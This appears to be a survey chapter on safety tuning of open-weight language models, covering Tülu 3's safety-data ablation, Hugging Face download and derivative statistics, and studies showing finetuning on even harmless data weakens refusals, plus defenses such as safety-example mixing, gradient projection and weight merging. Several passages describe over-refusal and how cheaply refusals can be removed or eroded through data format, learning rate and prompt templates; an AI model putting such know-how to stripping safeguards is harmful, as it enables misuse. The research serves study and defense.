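None of this shows what a given set of safety examples does, since the models differ in base, data and method. Isolating that effect requires two models that differ only in their safety data, and few developers had published enough for outsiders to make the comparison. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) made it themselves in *Tülu 3*, and released their data, code and intermediate models with the results. The project, at the Allen Institute for AI, tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages: instruction finetuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, the model earns a reward only when a program can confirm that its answer is right, as with a sum or an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs.

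The instruction data contained 939,344 prompts, about 111,000 (12%) of which concerned safety and other requests the model should turn down. Lambert and colleagues removed these, retrained the 8-billion-parameter model and repeated their tests. The average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. No other score moved by more than two points, with mathematics improving slightly and coding getting slightly worse. They concluded that safety data was "generally orthogonal" to the rest, so a developer could add or omit it with little effect on other skills.

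This supports treating safety tuning as a separate choice, and is evidence against the idea that a model must be less capable to be safe. A score of 74.7 is still well above zero, perhaps because many of the remaining answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which refuse some requests. Developers who train a model on answers from such models may unintentionally teach it to refuse some requests too.

Lambert and colleagues also tried to reduce over-refusal. They trained their model on contrastive prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble ones it should decline, and found that these helped stop it from refusing safe requests. Meta had mostly shown its model what to refuse, whereas contrastive prompts also show a model which similar requests to answer. This addresses the problem *XSTest* had identified, because the model can no longer decide whether to refuse from an alarming word alone.

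Safety slipped during the later stages of tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 after instruction finetuning to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 at the end, while its average over all tests rose from 60.6 to 65.1. The 70-billion-parameter model also lost about six points on safety. Both scores fell even though about 15% of the available preference prompts concerned safety, so a developer who is trying to preserve refusals can still lose a few while improving other things.

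Other groups had tuned Llama 3.1 70B too, and the tests in *Tülu 3* allow a comparison. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the answers to those of a reference model, and a higher number is better in both columns:

| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety (six tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (Meta) | 33.4 | 76.5 |
| Hermes 3 (Nous Research) | 28.4 | 57.9 |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 66.1 | 69.0 |
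| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute) | 49.8 | 88.3 |

All four models derive from the same base model, and their safety scores span 30 points. They also rank differently on conversation and safety. Nvidia's version, the only one that started from Meta's tuned model, doubled that model's conversation score but scored 7.5 points lower on safety. The exact figures may be unreliable because Lambert and colleagues developed their model against these safety tests and had no unseen ones to check it on, and because formatting errors caused some of the lowest scores in their comparisons. Neither problem is likely to explain the wide gap between Hermes and Tülu.

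Developers have since put far more computation into the last of the three stages, most famously for DeepSeek-R1, but they still have to train models to refuse as a deliberate step. Meta began with a few thousand handwritten safety examples, and by August 2025 OpenAI was using deliberative alignment for gpt-oss.

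## How tuned models spread through downloads, 2020 to 2026

Anyone could download Llama 2-Chat, Zephyr or Tülu 3 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The site records how often people download each model, and these records are the best evidence of how far tuned models have spread and who changes them after release. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) made the largest study of these records, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, using weekly logs of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Leaving these models out removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads.

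Download logs don't record training methods, so Longpre and colleagues paid four annotators to look them up in papers and model cards, the documentation pages published with models. The annotators covered 2,875 models, each among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, which together account for 49.6% of all downloads. In its spring report on open models, Hugging Face (2026) gives the same 49.6% as the share of just 200 models, which looks like a misreading of the weekly selection rule.

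Models trained with RLHF made up 0.1% of the annotated downloads up to 2022 and 4.1% in the first eight months of 2025. Between the same two periods, instruction finetuning rose from 0.1% to 6.5% and PEFT from 0.7% to 8.8%. These shares overlap because one model can count under several methods. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model needs less memory, rose from almost nothing to 12.2%.

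Longpre and colleagues summarise these changes with multipliers that look far too small: 4.5 for RLHF, 2.2 for instruction finetuning and 1.4 for PEFT. The reason is that the multipliers compare 2025 with all earlier downloads pooled together, including those of 2023 and 2024. Dividing each 2025 share by its multiplier gives the earlier average:

| Method | Up to 2022 | 2025 | Multiplier | Implied average before 2025 |
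|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.1% | 4.1% | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| Instruction finetuning | 0.1% | 6.5% | 2.2 | 3.0% |
| PEFT | 0.7% | 8.8% | 1.4 | 6.3% |
| Quantization | 0.0% | 12.2% | 5.3 | 2.3% |

RLHF's share grew about 41-fold from the years up to 2022, but the starting figure of 0.1% is rounded. The true value could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would make the increase between 27-fold and 82-fold. The multipliers are less sensitive to rounding, but they don't show when the change happened. PEFT had already reached 6.1% in 2023 and 6.5% in 2024, so two-thirds of its rise came before the period covered by the multiplier of 1.4.

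### What the shares include and miss

Hugging Face's download total includes image, speech and video models as well as language models. In 2025, text generators made up 20.3% of downloads, image generators 23.0%, and models that classify text or turn it into numbers for search 22.9%. If all the RLHF-trained and instruction-tuned models in the sample were text generators, RLHF models accounted for about a fifth of text-generation downloads and instruction-tuned models for about a third. These fractions are probably a little high, because some tuned models belong to other categories, such as models that produce both text and images.

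Text generators had a 21.0% share up to 2022, slightly more than in 2025, but almost none of the early ones had gone through RLHF or instruction finetuning. The growth in tuning therefore does not come from a change in the mix of models.

The 8.8% figure for PEFT is a poor guide to how many people finetune language models, because much PEFT has nothing to do with chat models. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, thousands of people made LoRA adapters for it, typically to teach it an artistic style. Longpre and colleagues describe these adapters as part of a wider shift from company-led development to volunteers. The adapters' timing also matches the jump in PEFT by 2023. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that another image generator, FLUX.1-dev, had the most direct derivatives of any model on the site.

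The shares for RLHF and instruction finetuning, by contrast, are probably too low. When one model was derived from another, the annotators recorded only the methods used in the last step, so a quantized copy of an RLHF-trained model does not count as RLHF. Such copies are popular. Among models created in the year to August 2025, compressed versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had 1.0% and 0.9% of downloads, respectively. Neither counts toward the share for instruction finetuning, although both original models were instruction-tuned.

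The annotators also relied on what developers published, so they could not record undocumented training. They did not cover the other half of downloads, which went to hundreds of thousands of less popular models, probably including most finetunes by individuals.

A download doesn't necessarily mean that somebody is using the model. Hugging Face's public counter registers any web request for a model's files, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically fetches a small 2022 model called OPT-125M when its developers test new code. Such requests can greatly inflate the count. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, citing Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, says in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for text search, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is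 about 70% of what Longpre and colleagues counted for the entire site over five years. The counts probably differ largely because Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day.

Downloads can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and then serve it to millions of customers. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes the concentration it measures as "download-based", and the term applies to all these figures. They are better for following broad trends than for estimating how many people rely on a model.

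### Repackagers and other intermediaries

Longpre and colleagues also traced which of the popular models derived from others. Models made by supervised finetuning accounted for 21% of downloads, those made by further pretraining for 16%, and quantized models for 4%. Supervised finetuning here includes uses such as training an older model to sort customer reviews into positive and negative, so the 21% does not measure the share of retuned chatbots. About 7% of downloads were of models that had been modified at least twice.

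Models made by companies accounted for 69.2% of downloads up to 2022 and 37.0% in 2025. Over the same period, the share for models from individual users with no declared organisation rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. Some of the most downloaded accounts belong to intermediaries, who convert other developers' models into forms that are easier to run. Among models created in the year to August 2025, one such account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) combined. It and two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, together had over 22%.

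Longpre and colleagues compare these intermediaries to cloud providers, because they turn large models into something ordinary users can run. An intermediary chooses which version of a model to convert, how much to compress it, and what to include with the weights, and the developer has no control over these choices. The intermediary may, for example, leave out a recommended system prompt like Mistral's.

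This layer of intermediaries kept growing in 2026. 华尔街见闻, citing a Hugging Face report, says the number of model repositories on the site grew by 21.5% in the first seven months of the year, while the number that declared support for GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, grew by 464%. People also build new models from the intermediaries' copies. According to Constellation Research, the same report ranks Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-finetune copies, as the third-largest source of derivative models, behind Qwen and Google. Someone who finetunes an Unsloth copy of a Qwen model gets it from Unsloth instead of directly from the developer that did the safety tuning.

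Developers have disclosed less about their training data. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose makers had named their data and made it available. By 2025 this had fallen to 39.8%, and the share with no disclosure had risen from 9.8% to 43.1%. For derivatives, the annotators considered only the data from the latest modification, so a finetune of a well-documented model counts as undisclosed if its maker does not describe the new data.

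This makes it hard to judge a finetuned model without testing it. A person who downloads one often cannot find out whether the finetuning examples included refusals or helpful answers to harmful requests. Large developers also often leave out details of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

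### Model families

Derivatives can have derivatives of their own, and Laufer and colleagues mapped the resulting family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using tags in which a model's maker names its parent. The family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 147 members across five generations when they collected the data. IBM's original had eighteen direct descendants, five of them finetunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of these, both finetunes, had descendants themselves, and one had many more than the other.

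In other families too, quantized copies and adapters are far less likely than finetunes to have descendants. A few early finetunes can therefore determine what much of a family inherits. If the more prolific of Granite's two finetunes had lost some of IBM's safety tuning, everyone who built on it would have started from the weakened version, possibly without knowing it.

Laufer and colleagues did not test for this, but they found that licence restrictions can disappear between generations. Some licences restrict how people may use a model, and developers intend those restrictions to apply to derivatives. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 links between a parent model and its child, mostly from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When makers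 of Gemma derivatives declared a different licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues say these changes may breach the original terms, and suggest that the pressure towards openness outweighs any fear of enforcement.

A derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated", which finetuning software inserts. Even if the developer published safety tests for the original model, a derivative's card is less likely to contain any, and the original results no longer apply to the changed weights.

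Laufer and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that two finetunes of the same parent tend to have tags and other descriptive data more like each other's than like the parent's. This suggests that people change models in similar ways. For example, they often turn a model that supports many languages into one that lists only English. The study did not compare the models' weights or answers, so two siblings with nearly identical tags could differ greatly in what they refuse.

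### Qwen overtakes Llama

The language models that people build on have changed almost completely since 2023. Lambert and Brand (*The ATOM Report*, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models. They left out image generators and models for text search, which removes the largest problem with the site-wide figures. They identified derivatives by the tags that name a parent model and counted only derivatives with more than five downloads. They also excluded copies merely converted for local use, so their figures come closer to counting real finetunes and adapters.

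In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were built on Mistral's models. Meta's Llama then took the lead and peaked at 44% in August 2024. Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, by which time Llama had fallen to 11%. Lambert and Brand warn that spam distorted the figures for June 2024 despite their filter, but the broader trend is clear without that month. Qwen also led in total downloads by March 2026, with 942 million to Llama's 476 million.

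Qwen comes in many sizes, including very small ones, which helps explain its lead. Liu, Yu and colleagues read 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face for *When Models Meet Users* (2026). They found that people mainly finetune the smaller models and struggle to do so even with LoRA. Larger models also have derivatives, often made by companies. According to 华尔街见闻, most open models with over 100 billion parameters released by American organisations in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese models, for example by finetuning or compression.

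Safety tuning by one company therefore now matters to a very large number of derivatives, though the count depends on what qualifies as a derivative. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), which is about what that daily rate would produce. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Qwen team's own figure was already over 300,000 in August. All of these counts leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Interconnects gives the example of Composer, a coding model that the software company Cursor finetuned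 from a large Chinese model for its own product.

Most people who download a language model get one that its developer has already tuned. Of the ten most downloaded models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as of May 2026, seven have "Instruct" in their names, according to Lambert and Brand. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct leads with 152 million downloads. One exception is the largest Llama 3.1, whose base version had 20.6 million downloads against 3.9 million for the tuned one. Old models also remain in circulation. Almost three years after its release, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat was still among the ten most downloaded models in its size class, with 15.5 million downloads in total.

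### How many derivatives still refuse

None of these sources measured how many derivatives kept their safety tuning. A rising share for RLHF means that more of the models people download were trained on preferences, but that training may not cover safety. Zephyr was trained this way, and its makers had not considered safety. More people are changing models if the share for PEFT rises, but that share doesn't measure the effect on refusals. Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to report a model's harmful compliance, and makers who never tested for it have no results to report.

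The published totals for Qwen and Llama combine derivatives of base models with derivatives of instruct models. The difference matters because a derivative of a base model had little or no safety tuning to lose, whereas a derivative of an instruct model may have had a great deal. Researchers could separate the two groups, since the tags often identify the exact parent. They can also roughly count the models whose refusals were removed on purpose, because some makers advertise this. Makers who weakened refusals by accident probably don't know it, so their models are harder to count.

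Users' complaints provide little information either. Liu and colleagues read 662 threads, of which only four concerned bias or moderation, compared with 137 about access and licences. Most of the 662 were about developers' original releases, and the sample left out models whose discussions were mainly political, so it is weak evidence about derivatives. At most it suggests that people who adapt models seldom raise these issues in public.

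Researchers would have to run the models to find out. Putting StrongREJECT's 313 forbidden requests to 170,000 Qwen derivatives would produce about 53 million answers to grade, and checking whether the models were still useful would require further tests. Testing a sample would take much less work, and sampling is attractive because downloads are so concentrated. In Hugging Face's summer figures, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Testing only those would give a good picture of what most users receive. It could still miss the most dangerous derivatives, since one determined user is enough to do harm with a model, and 85.6% of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads.

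## Finetuning is found to weaken safety training, 2023 to 2026

Testing every derivative on Hugging Face would be a huge job, but researchers can finetune one safety-tuned model and compare its refusals before and after. The best-known experiment of this kind appeared in October 2023 and undermined an assumption behind how companies were starting to use these models.

In mid-2023, a company that wanted its own chatbot could finetune a model whose developer had already done the safety work. Meta's guide to Llama 2 recommended this, and in August OpenAI began letting customers finetune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on OpenAI's servers. The arguments that these models were safe concerned the versions their developers had released. According to *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI had argued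 that a model like GPT-3.5 is not high-risk if its provider rules out high-risk uses, checks for possible misuse and takes reasonable steps to reduce it. That argument holds for a customised model only if the safeguards survive customisation, and hardly anyone had tested whether they do.

### Harmless data, more harmful answers

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, the smallest of Meta's safety-tuned chat models. To test them, they collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 subjects that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies restrict, such as malware, fraud and political campaigning. GPT-4 judged each answer against the policy on a scale from 1 to 5. Their main measure, the harmfulness rate, is the share of answers that scored 5, meaning that the model did just what the user wanted. When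 people marked 400 answers as well, they agreed with GPT-4 moderately on the exact score and much better on whether an answer was harmful at all. (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.54 and 0.79 respectively.)

Finetuning on small sets of examples that the researchers had designed to undo safety training raised the rate to as much as 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama. In the same months, other researchers showed that deliberately removing safety training was cheap even for large models. One group, which Toh and Jain (2026) cite in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200.

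More surprisingly, ordinary data also weakened the refusals. Qi and colleagues finetuned Llama on three popular public datasets, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on two of them. The first, Alpaca, contains 52,000 machine-written examples and was used to train the Stanford model of the same name. The second, Dolly, contains about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. The third, LLaVA-Instruct, is used to teach language models to discuss images. The researchers trained Llama with the officially recommended settings, going through each dataset once.

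| Finetuning data | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | After | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% | – | – |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset has its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues used both before and after finetuning.

After finetuning on Alpaca, Llama gave fully harmful answers to 53 of 330 requests, up from one. It still held back on about five requests in six, but its developer may not know that anything has changed. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a tutor for schoolchildren and trusts the original model's safeguards without checking them again.

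Finetuning weakened safety training more on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other subjects, in both models and with every harmless dataset. A developer who retested only for hate speech could therefore miss much of the damage.

These rates may not be typical, for two reasons. First, Qi and colleagues searched for sensitive phrases and removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a developer who takes no precautions. Developers who use the unedited datasets train on a few refusals, so their models might lose less of their safety training. Second, few people would have a good reason to finetune these models on Alpaca. An older and weaker model wrote its answers, and training on them lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, from 8.00 to 6.68. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned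 After Fine-tuning*, repeated the experiment with Llama and found that it did not get better at following instructions either. The results show that harmless data can weaken refusals, but they provide less evidence about developers who finetune for a sensible goal and reach it.

### The content and format of the data

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) finetuned the same Llama model on school mathematics and several other kinds of harmless data, using only 100 examples at a time. They repeated each experiment five times. They then gave the model the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set, and had GPT-3.5 judge the answers. Before finetuning, the model fully complied with none of the instructions.

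| 100 harmless examples | Harmful compliance afterwards |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, chosen at random | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca, mathematics and unit conversion | 56.3% |
| Alpaca, chosen at random, answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 41.0% |

Rewriting the answers as lists more than quadrupled the loss, although the questions were the same and the answers' content had hardly changed. He and colleagues suggest that the opening words may be responsible. A refusal typically opens with something like "I'm sorry", and a model that has just learned to start with "1." is less likely to open that way. A developer can't judge a dataset's risk by looking for offensive content. One set of 100 harmless examples led to 71% compliance, slightly more than 100 openly harmful ones.

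The mathematics model gained little accuracy relative to the safety it lost. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 18.4% to 21.0%, while harmful compliance rose from zero to 41%. Harmful compliance also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The standard deviation for GSM8K was 17.5 percentage points, so a developer who trains once could easily see an increase half as large as the average or one and a half times as large.

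He and colleagues could also use their ranking to find safer data. Finetuning on the 100 Alpaca examples they expected to be safest produced only 3.8% compliance. In the later paper *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues select data by comparing whole distributions of examples, because judging examples one at a time can miss patterns that only appear across the set.

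Finetuning on some specialised data does very little harm to safety training. Lyu and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ChatDoctor, a collection of medical conversations, and tested it on DirectHarm4, their set of 400 blunt harmful requests on four subjects where finetuned models tend to fail. The model complied with 4.5% of the requests before finetuning and about 3% afterwards. Compliance rose from 2.75% to 11% when the same model was trained on GSM8K, and to 36% when it was trained on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. Perhaps doctors' answers are cautious enough to keep the model cautious. Finetuning does not always weaken safety, and the loss in these three cases ranges from nothing to more than 30 points.

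### Learning rate, batch size and duration

A developer also chooses the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the batch size, which is the number of examples averaged over before each step. Large steps and small batches make training fast but erratic.

Learning rate and batch size both matter a lot for safety. When Qi and colleagues finetuned Llama on Alpaca with the recommended settings, it complied with 16.1% of their harmful requests. When they used two and a half times the learning rate and one-eighth of the batch size, with the same model, data and test, it complied with 46.4%.

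The effect of training duration is less clear. Five passes through Alpaca instead of one lowered the rate of harmful compliance from 16.1% to 13.0% for Llama and from 31.8% to 23.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted, which made them worse at answering anything, including harmful requests. Lyu and colleagues, however, found that longer training on mathematics generally increased harmful compliance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists this among several disagreements and attributes them to researchers usually running an experiment only once, with one group of settings, because training is expensive. Given how much He's five runs differed, some of the published disagreements may be noise.

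### LoRA against full finetuning

LoRA needs fewer computing resources than full finetuning, but freezing the original weights does not necessarily make it safer.

Studies conflict on whether LoRA weakens safety training more than full finetuning does. Qi and colleagues found that Llama complied with 25.2% of harmful requests after LoRA finetuning on Alpaca, compared with 16.1% after full finetuning. Two other parameter-efficient methods gave rates of 26.4% and 24.8%. But Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found the opposite when they trained the same model on Dolly. It complied with 3.7% of AdvBench requests after LoRA and 16.0% after full finetuning.

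Part of the explanation is that Qi and colleagues used the recommended settings for each method, including a batch of 16 examples for LoRA and 128 for full finetuning. Full finetuning with a batch of 16 gave 23.6%, almost the same as LoRA. This suggests that the settings matter more than the choice between LoRA and full finetuning, although it is not a clean test because learning rates for the two methods aren't directly comparable.

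Kim and colleagues attribute their result to LoRA limiting the size of the change to the weights, and they found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to comply more. Strictly speaking, LoRA limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, and the matrix can still move a long way in those directions if the learning rate is high. This may be why LoRA gave no protection in Qi's experiments. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, from 2026, also starts from the observation that finetuning often compromises safety even with LoRA.

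### Prompt templates

Every message to a chat model arrives inside a template, which consists of the chat format's markers and sometimes a system prompt. Lyu and colleagues found that using the same template in finetuning and in the finished product can harm safety. Developers normally do this because a model performs best on input that resembles its training data.

Researchers finetuned Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K with and without Meta's safety prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful but safe, and then tested each version with and without the prompt.

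| Safety prompt in finetuning | Safety prompt in use | Mathematics accuracy | Compliance on DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| No | Yes | 30.0% | 1.1% |

The original model had complied with 2.75% of the requests without the prompt and none with it. A developer who included the safety prompt throughout therefore got the worst result of the four. A plausible reason is that the training examples paired the prompt with thousands of answers and no refusals, so the model learned to answer when the prompt was present. Lyu and colleagues say they don't fully understand the effect.

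Lyu and colleagues advise finetuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards. In the experiment above, this lowered mathematics accuracy by about three points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it lowered accuracy by less than one point and reduced compliance from 27.0% to 4.5%, compared with using the prompt throughout. However, finetuning has to leave out safety prompts altogether, because safety still dropped noticeably when they trained with one safety prompt and tested with another.

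This helps a company that runs its own chatbot and controls what goes in front of each message. It does less for someone who uploads the finetuned weights, because other people can run them without the prompt. Without it, the model in the bottom row of the table complies with 11% of the requests instead of 1.1%.

### Is careless training to blame?

Kim and colleagues argue that the damage to safety comes mostly from poor training choices, and that a developer who trains carefully can avoid most of it without any special safety method. By varying the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each training step, they reduced Llama's compliance on AdvBench after finetuning on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.6%. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89, so it had not simply learned less. On Alpaca, they reduced compliance from 18.5% to 8.1%, though the MT-Bench score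 fell slightly.

Three teams finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on almost the same version of Alpaca, prompted it with the AdvBench instructions and searched the answers for refusal phrases. Qi and colleagues counted 5.2% of the answers as harmful, Kim and colleagues 18.5%, and He and colleagues 43.6%. The training data was too similar to explain this eightfold difference. Much of it probably comes from the training settings, since He and colleagues' default learning rate was two and a half times that of Qi and colleagues, though the system prompts may also have differed.

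The same comparison also weakens the argument, because a model can do well on AdvBench after losing some of its safety training. With the recommended settings, Qi and colleagues' model had a rate of only 5.2% on AdvBench, but it fully complied with 53 of the 330 requests (16.1%) they had drawn from the companies' policies, so it had clearly lost some of its safety training. Kim and colleagues get a model down to about the same rate on AdvBench, which therefore doesn't show that its safety training is intact.

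AdvBench seems to be too easy a test for detecting weakened safety training. Lyu and colleagues' mathematics model complied with 0.26% of the requests in AdvBench and 11% of those in DirectHarm4, as scored by the same judge. Kim and colleagues report that finetuning on Orca left compliance on AdvBench at 0.2% or less, which they take as evidence that some instruction datasets are safe. When Lyu and colleagues finetuned on OpenOrca, the open version of Orca, compliance was 2.1% on AdvBench but 36% on DirectHarm4.

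Careful settings helped less in Kim and colleagues' own harder tests. On WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests with the kinds of tricks people use against chatbots, careful settings lowered compliance from 57.5% to 48.9%. Some of the remaining compliance is not due to finetuning, since such tricks also work on unmodified models. Careful settings also made Llama less willing to help with complex but harmless prompts, on which its score fell from 80.5 to 74.8. On two newer small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3, careful settings greatly reduced compliance on AdvBench, but it remained at 13% and 18%.

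Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to doubt that good settings can remove the problem entirely. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, they analyse two common ways of finetuning with safety in mind and derive limits on how much safety and new capability a model can have at the same time. The limits depend on factors such as the similarity of the data. This is compatible with Kim's experiments, because a carelessly finetuned model can be far from the limit, and better training can then improve it a great deal.

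So careless training probably explains the largest accidental losses, such as the 46% in Qi's aggressive runs, but it doesn't explain the 12% to 19% that remained with the recommended settings. This explanation applies only to accidents, since someone who wants to remove the refusals also chooses the settings.

### What a careful developer can do

Some developers try to make a model resistant to finetuning before they release it. The person who finetunes it can also help preserve its safety training, most obviously by choosing the training settings carefully. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that finding good settings is expensive, because it requires training the model several times and testing each version.

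A more direct method is to mix safety examples, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, into the finetuning data. Bianchi and colleagues proposed this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), where they worked with Meta's first Llama, a model with no safety tuning. As *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) summarises it, they found that a small number of examples made a model much safer without making it less useful. Others then tried the same examples on models that already had safety training to protect:

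| Study | Model and finetuning data | Test | Without safety examples | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | Their 330 requests | 31.8% | 19.7–22.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | AdvBench | 18.5% | 9.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.8% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat, GSM8K | DirectHarm4 | 11.0% | 0.25% |
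| Lyu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat, GSM8K | Disguised requests | 22% | 14% |

Adding safety examples to the finetuning data made models safer every time, but seldom as safe as they had been before finetuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo had originally complied with 5.5% of Qi's harmful requests. Adding 1,000 safety examples worked no better than adding 250, though even 1,000 made up only about 2% of the finetuning examples. The share was roughly 5% in Lyu's much more successful experiment, which may partly explain the difference.

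The quality of safety training may matter as much as the quantity. Qi and colleagues point out that OpenAI had used RLHF to make its model safe, while their own repair relied on imitating a few written refusals. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that the company behind a model rarely shares its safety data, and that the data other developers can get is usually worse.

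The bottom row of the table shows a more serious limit. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 questions that begin like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. The original model complied with 4% of them. After finetuning on GSM8K, it complied with 22%. Safety examples reduced this only to 14%, although they had almost eliminated compliance with blunt requests. The examples were themselves blunt requests, and the model apparently learned to refuse that kind. Finetuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards worked better, reducing compliance to 5%, or 4% when combined with safety examples.

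*AsFT* (2025) reports that mixing safety examples into the finetuning data works well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmful answers increase rapidly outside it.

A stricter approach uses the safety examples to correct the training itself. Kim and colleagues tested a method of this kind called A-GEM, which compares two gradients at every step. Write $g$ for the gradient on the new task and $g_s$ for the gradient on the safety examples. If $g \cdot g_s$ is negative, the two conflict, and a step that improves the task would make the model worse on the safety examples. The method then replaces $g$ with

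$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot g_s}{g_s \cdot g_s}\, g_s$$

which removes the conflicting part and keeps the rest. On Dolly this reduced compliance on AdvBench from 16.0% to 0.6%, a better result than ordinary mixing. It also reduced the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 3.81 and the score on complex but harmless prompts from 80.5 to 67.6. A developer who uses it may end up with a very safe model that has learned little and refuses too much.

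### Going back to the original weights

Anyone who finetunes a downloaded model still has the original, and can use it to undo some of the damage without any safety data. The simplest way is to merge the two models by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{finetuned}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the finetuned model, and setting it to one gives the original. Kim and colleagues found that an equal mixture reduced compliance on AdvBench to below 3%, while the MT-Bench score stayed fairly steady. Farn and colleagues also propose merging the original and finetuned models. The method is attractive because it takes minutes and a developer can try several values of $\lambda$ on the same pair of models.

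Kim and colleagues' preferred method does something similar during training. It keeps a running average of the weights so that no single step can change the model much. Compliance on AdvBench was 2.7% after finetuning on Dolly and 3.1% after Alpaca, and MT-Bench scores were close to or better than those from ordinary finetuning. On WildJailbreak, Llama's compliance fell to 37%, clearly lower than with careful settings alone, but Qwen2.5-3B's was still 71%. Giving the older weights more influence eliminated compliance on AdvBench, but it also reduced Llama's MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 3.29 because the model could no longer learn the new task properly.

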